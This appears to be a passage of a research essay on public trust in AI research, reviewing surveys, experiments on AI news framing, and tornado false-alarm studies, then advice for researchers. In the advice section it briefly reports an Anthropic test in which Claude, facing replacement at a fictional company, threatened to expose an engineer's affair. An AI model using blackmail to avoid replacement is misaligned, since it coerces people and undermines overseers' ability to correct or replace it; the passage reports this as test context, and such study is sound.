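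Overall ratings of AI scientists barely changed between 2024 and 2025, although many more people were using AI. The second survey came before the blackmail headlines, the ransomware statistic and the extinction warnings of 2026, so it can't show whether those affected the ratings. Respondents may also have taken "AI scientists" to mean the people who build AI rather than those who study its dangers.

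People can expect harm from AI and still support research on it. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, but 61% supported research involving AI. Fewer supported industry funding (52%) or federal funding (47%) for that research.

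Eom and colleagues also grouped people by their general regard for science as a source of knowledge and guidance. Among those with the highest regard, 75% supported AI research, compared with 50% of those with the lowest. But similar shares of the two groups, 48% and 53%, rated the risk to society very or extremely high. An exaggerated story could therefore make people more afraid of AI or reduce their support for research without doing both. The breakdowns of research support by party, age and education are unreliable because the tables print the federal funding figures under the heading for research.

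*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. In that survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. The September 2026 polls also found widespread distrust of AI company leaders. None of these surveys separately measured trust in safety researchers, many of whom work for those companies.

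### Experiments with AI news

People can distrust AI advances even when the news about them is ordinary. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, gave 1,491 Americans three short texts on language, medicine and dating, taken from news and science websites. Half the participants read about AI, and the others read about different scientific advances in the same fields. Those who read about AI trusted the advance less in every field, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating.

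The largest gap was between the two texts on dating, which were the least comparable. The AI text was about relationships with chatbots, and the other was about brain chemicals involved in love. Somebody can dislike the idea of a chatbot girlfriend without distrusting AI research. The gap was small between the medical texts, which were better matched. One described software that detects cervical cancer, and the other described an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer.

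Nikolova and Angrisani asked people whether they trusted the advance, not whether they trusted the scientists behind it, and did not compare exaggerated texts with accurate ones. But their results show why the ideal experiment needs an accurate AI story for comparison. Without one, researchers could mistake a general wariness of AI for a reaction to hype.

A larger set of experiments tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three studies. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so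 that their tone would be similar.

Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms mostly did not fall. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests. It did not appear in the third and largest study. The paper's title is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, but such headlines seem unlikely to distract ordinary readers much from present harms. They might still distract lawmakers, who have limited time and must choose which bills to work on.

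Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three studies, including feelings towards AI and support for regulating it, but not trust in researchers.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 635 Chinese adults rated their trust in science from 0 to 100 before and after reading about an AI risk. Each participant spent 40 seconds looking at an imitation post from the social network Weibo. The post described either a visible or an invisible AI risk and came from one of six sources: scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI.

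Zhang released the data in June 2026, but no article with the results seems to have appeared yet. The design could show whether the same warning affects trust differently when it comes from a company or from a scientist. It can't show what exaggeration does, because Zhang didn't vary it. With only about 106 people for each source, it may also miss small differences.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* measured which warnings people find compelling, but not whether they trusted the people behind them. Participants repeatedly picked the most and least compelling of four messages drawn from a pool of 18 about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons and extinction. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about extinction ranked lowest. Because this method only ranks messages against each other, the extinction messages could have persuaded many people and still come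 last. The paper suggests that they did poorly because reminders of death make people defensive, but the ranking does not test that explanation.

An audience that chooses to hear an extreme warning may not react defensively. In March 2026 Nate Soares, a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard and answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people in the audience. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate and six lowered it. None of the ten people who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered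 it.

These people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and 40 others answered only the first survey. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker helped write up the results. It provides weak evidence about the public and no evidence about trust, but it shows that a stark warning can persuade some listeners.

### When scientists turn out to be wrong

Research outside AI suggests more directly that people trust science less after seeing scientists get things wrong. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, a German study of health behaviour, describes a preliminary test that used real statements scientists had made about COVID-19. Some participants saw statements that had turned out mostly correct, and others saw statements by the same scientists that had turned out mostly incorrect. Trust in science was 0.74 standard deviations lower in the second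 group, a large difference. That group also rated scientists' expertise, honesty and goodwill lower.

This is probably the nearest thing to the missing AI experiment. But the researchers compared wrong statements with right ones, so part of the difference may come from the right ones raising trust. People might also forgive an honest mistake early in a pandemic more easily than an exaggeration. The main study then found no evidence that changing people's trust changed what they intended to do about their health.

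Another experiment suggests that one institution's conduct can affect trust in a whole profession, though less than it affects trust in the institution. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* studied reactions to the journal's endorsement of Joe Biden in 2020. Learning about the endorsement greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal and made them slightly less likely to consider American scientists in general well informed and unbiased. If exaggeration works similarly, a misleading report from Anthropic would mainly reduce trust in Anthropic, with a smaller effect on trust in uninvolved university researchers.

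The table compares the experiments by the parts of the ideal test they contain.

| Experiment | About AI | Compared more and less exaggerated accounts | Participants saw a claim that had proved wrong | Measured trust in scientists or science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The hype effect* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nikolova and Angrisani | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | No | No | No |
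| Zhang | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| German COVID-19 test | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### False alarms about the weather

Weather services have worried for decades that too many false alarms will lead people to ignore warnings. Because these services have also kept records, weather warnings are the best-studied case of repeated false alarms. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning no tornado appears in the warned area while the warning is in effect.

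Some evidence suggests that false alarms lead to more deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in areas with different false alarm rates, controlling for factors such as tornado strength. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

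In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. Distrust may also partly cause the belief that warnings are inaccurate, since people who already distrust an agency may remember its mistakes better.

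Other studies found little or no effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?*. The actual rate of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also notice the false ones. But nearly all the counties had very high false alarm rates, averaging almost 90%, so the survey provides little evidence about what happens where false alarms are rare.

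*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) draws on phone interviews with 804 people shortly after 17 weather events. The county's actual rate of false alarms predicted whether people took precautions, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This result is harder to explain, but perhaps people copy neighbours who have stopped reacting. By contrast, a flood study summarised by PreventionWeb found that evacuation depended on how common people believed false alarms to be, though this belief again had no significant connection with the actual rate.

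Experiments can separate cause from effect better than surveys. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants used forecasts and computer advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that repeated false alarms had a significant but moderate effect on the 354 participants. But Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against a cry wolf effect, because reducing the rate of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. In another experiment, *Weathering Climate Change*, farmers who experienced false alarms in a game were willing to pay less for a real forecasting service.

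A single false alarm may do little harm when people value the warning system. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning* (2026) reports that public support for receiving alerts stayed strong after an unnecessary earthquake alert in Israel, although people tolerated false earthquake alerts less than false missile alerts.

These studies suggest that false alarms can reduce trust and compliance, but usually by less than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

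### How far the comparison with weather goes

AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make false alarms more or less harmful. A tornado warning names a place and a time, so everyone knows within about an hour whether it was right, but most of the AI warnings that people mock have no date. Tornado warnings also come from one agency, while AI warnings come from colonels, companies, academics and former employees. Readers who can't keep track of them may blame the whole field for one person's mistake, as in the earlier example of the careful and careless researchers.

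People under a tornado warning can also easily protect themselves, for example by going down to the basement, but most readers can do very little about a warning that AI may kill everyone. Compliance with such a warning is therefore much harder to measure, and an individual reader loses almost nothing by disbelieving it.

False alarms also differ from exaggerations. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what "false alarm" meant, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% described a warning given without good reason. People who gave the second definition tended to think false alarms were more frequent. Forecasters' false alarms are mostly of the first kind, but the 80% ransomware figure was of the second, because its authors published it without the evidence to support it. If people forgive honest mistakes more readily, the weather studies may underestimate the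 damage that exaggeration does.

Failing to warn people of a real danger can also lower trust, as Ripberger and colleagues found for tornadoes. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* makes a similar point about volcanoes. People later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean to have been justified even though the expected eruption never came, but failures to warn at volcanoes such as Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia brought lasting criticism. An AI researcher who keeps quiet to avoid looking foolish could do more damage to the field than one who gives a careful warning too early.

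*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found across ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but large risks because they expect others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources.

### What researchers can do

The usual advice to researchers is sensible, but hardly anyone has tested whether it increases trust in AI research.

Publishing evidence that others can check is probably the most useful step, though nobody appears to have measured its effect on readers' trust. Few readers will look up network addresses or read transcripts, so any effect would probably come through specialists and the journalists who call them. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) offers indirect support. It concludes that false alarms generally don't make people less likely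 to respond, as long as they understand the basis for the warning. In *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center quotes Walter calling for "transparent, well-communicated ongoing assessment" of how well AI regulation works, but his survey did not test this recommendation.

Even without any effect on trust, checkable evidence helps outsiders find mistakes sooner than they did with the MIT paper.

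Researchers can also put the test conditions in the first sentence. Anthropic could have written, "In a test at a fictional company, where the model had no acceptable way to avoid being replaced, Claude threatened to expose an engineer's affair." This is longer than "Claude blackmails engineer", but anyone shortening it would probably notice that they were removing the test conditions. Research on health news gives some reason to expect that reporters would keep the caveat and that careful wording would not reduce coverage. No one has measured how such wording affects trust in AI researchers.

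Better evidence supports admitting uncertainty, though it comes from weather forecasting. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments that compared the standard American warning, an outlined area on a map, with five versions that included the likelihood of a tornado. People trusted the versions with likelihoods more and understood the danger better, although colour-coding caused some misunderstandings.

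A single percentage is less suitable for the risk of extinction, because nobody can check it against earlier cases. It would be more honest to give a range, explain the assumptions behind it and say what evidence would change it. It is not known whether readers would trust this more or find it evasive.

Researchers sometimes worry that recommending action will make them look like campaigners. One randomised trial, *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, gives some reassurance. Participants read a post about a scientific finding, which for half of them included a recommendation. Average trust in science and scientists was 3.72 in both groups. However, a call to halt AI development is more controversial than most recommendations, and the *Nature* endorsement shows that taking sides in an election can reduce trust.

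The other common suggestion is to use outside evaluators. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave readers a source besides OpenAI, but nobody seems to have measured whether it made them trust the findings more. The closest experiments tested outside criticism rather than confirmation. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025), three groups of just over a hundred people read a scientist's claim and then somebody's disagreement with it. They trusted the scientist more when the critic lacked relevant expertise. Readers may therefore take an expert evaluator's objections seriously, and it seems reasonable to hope that they would do the same with its approval. To find out, an experimenter could show people the same AI test result with a company's name on it, an independent evaluator's name, or both.
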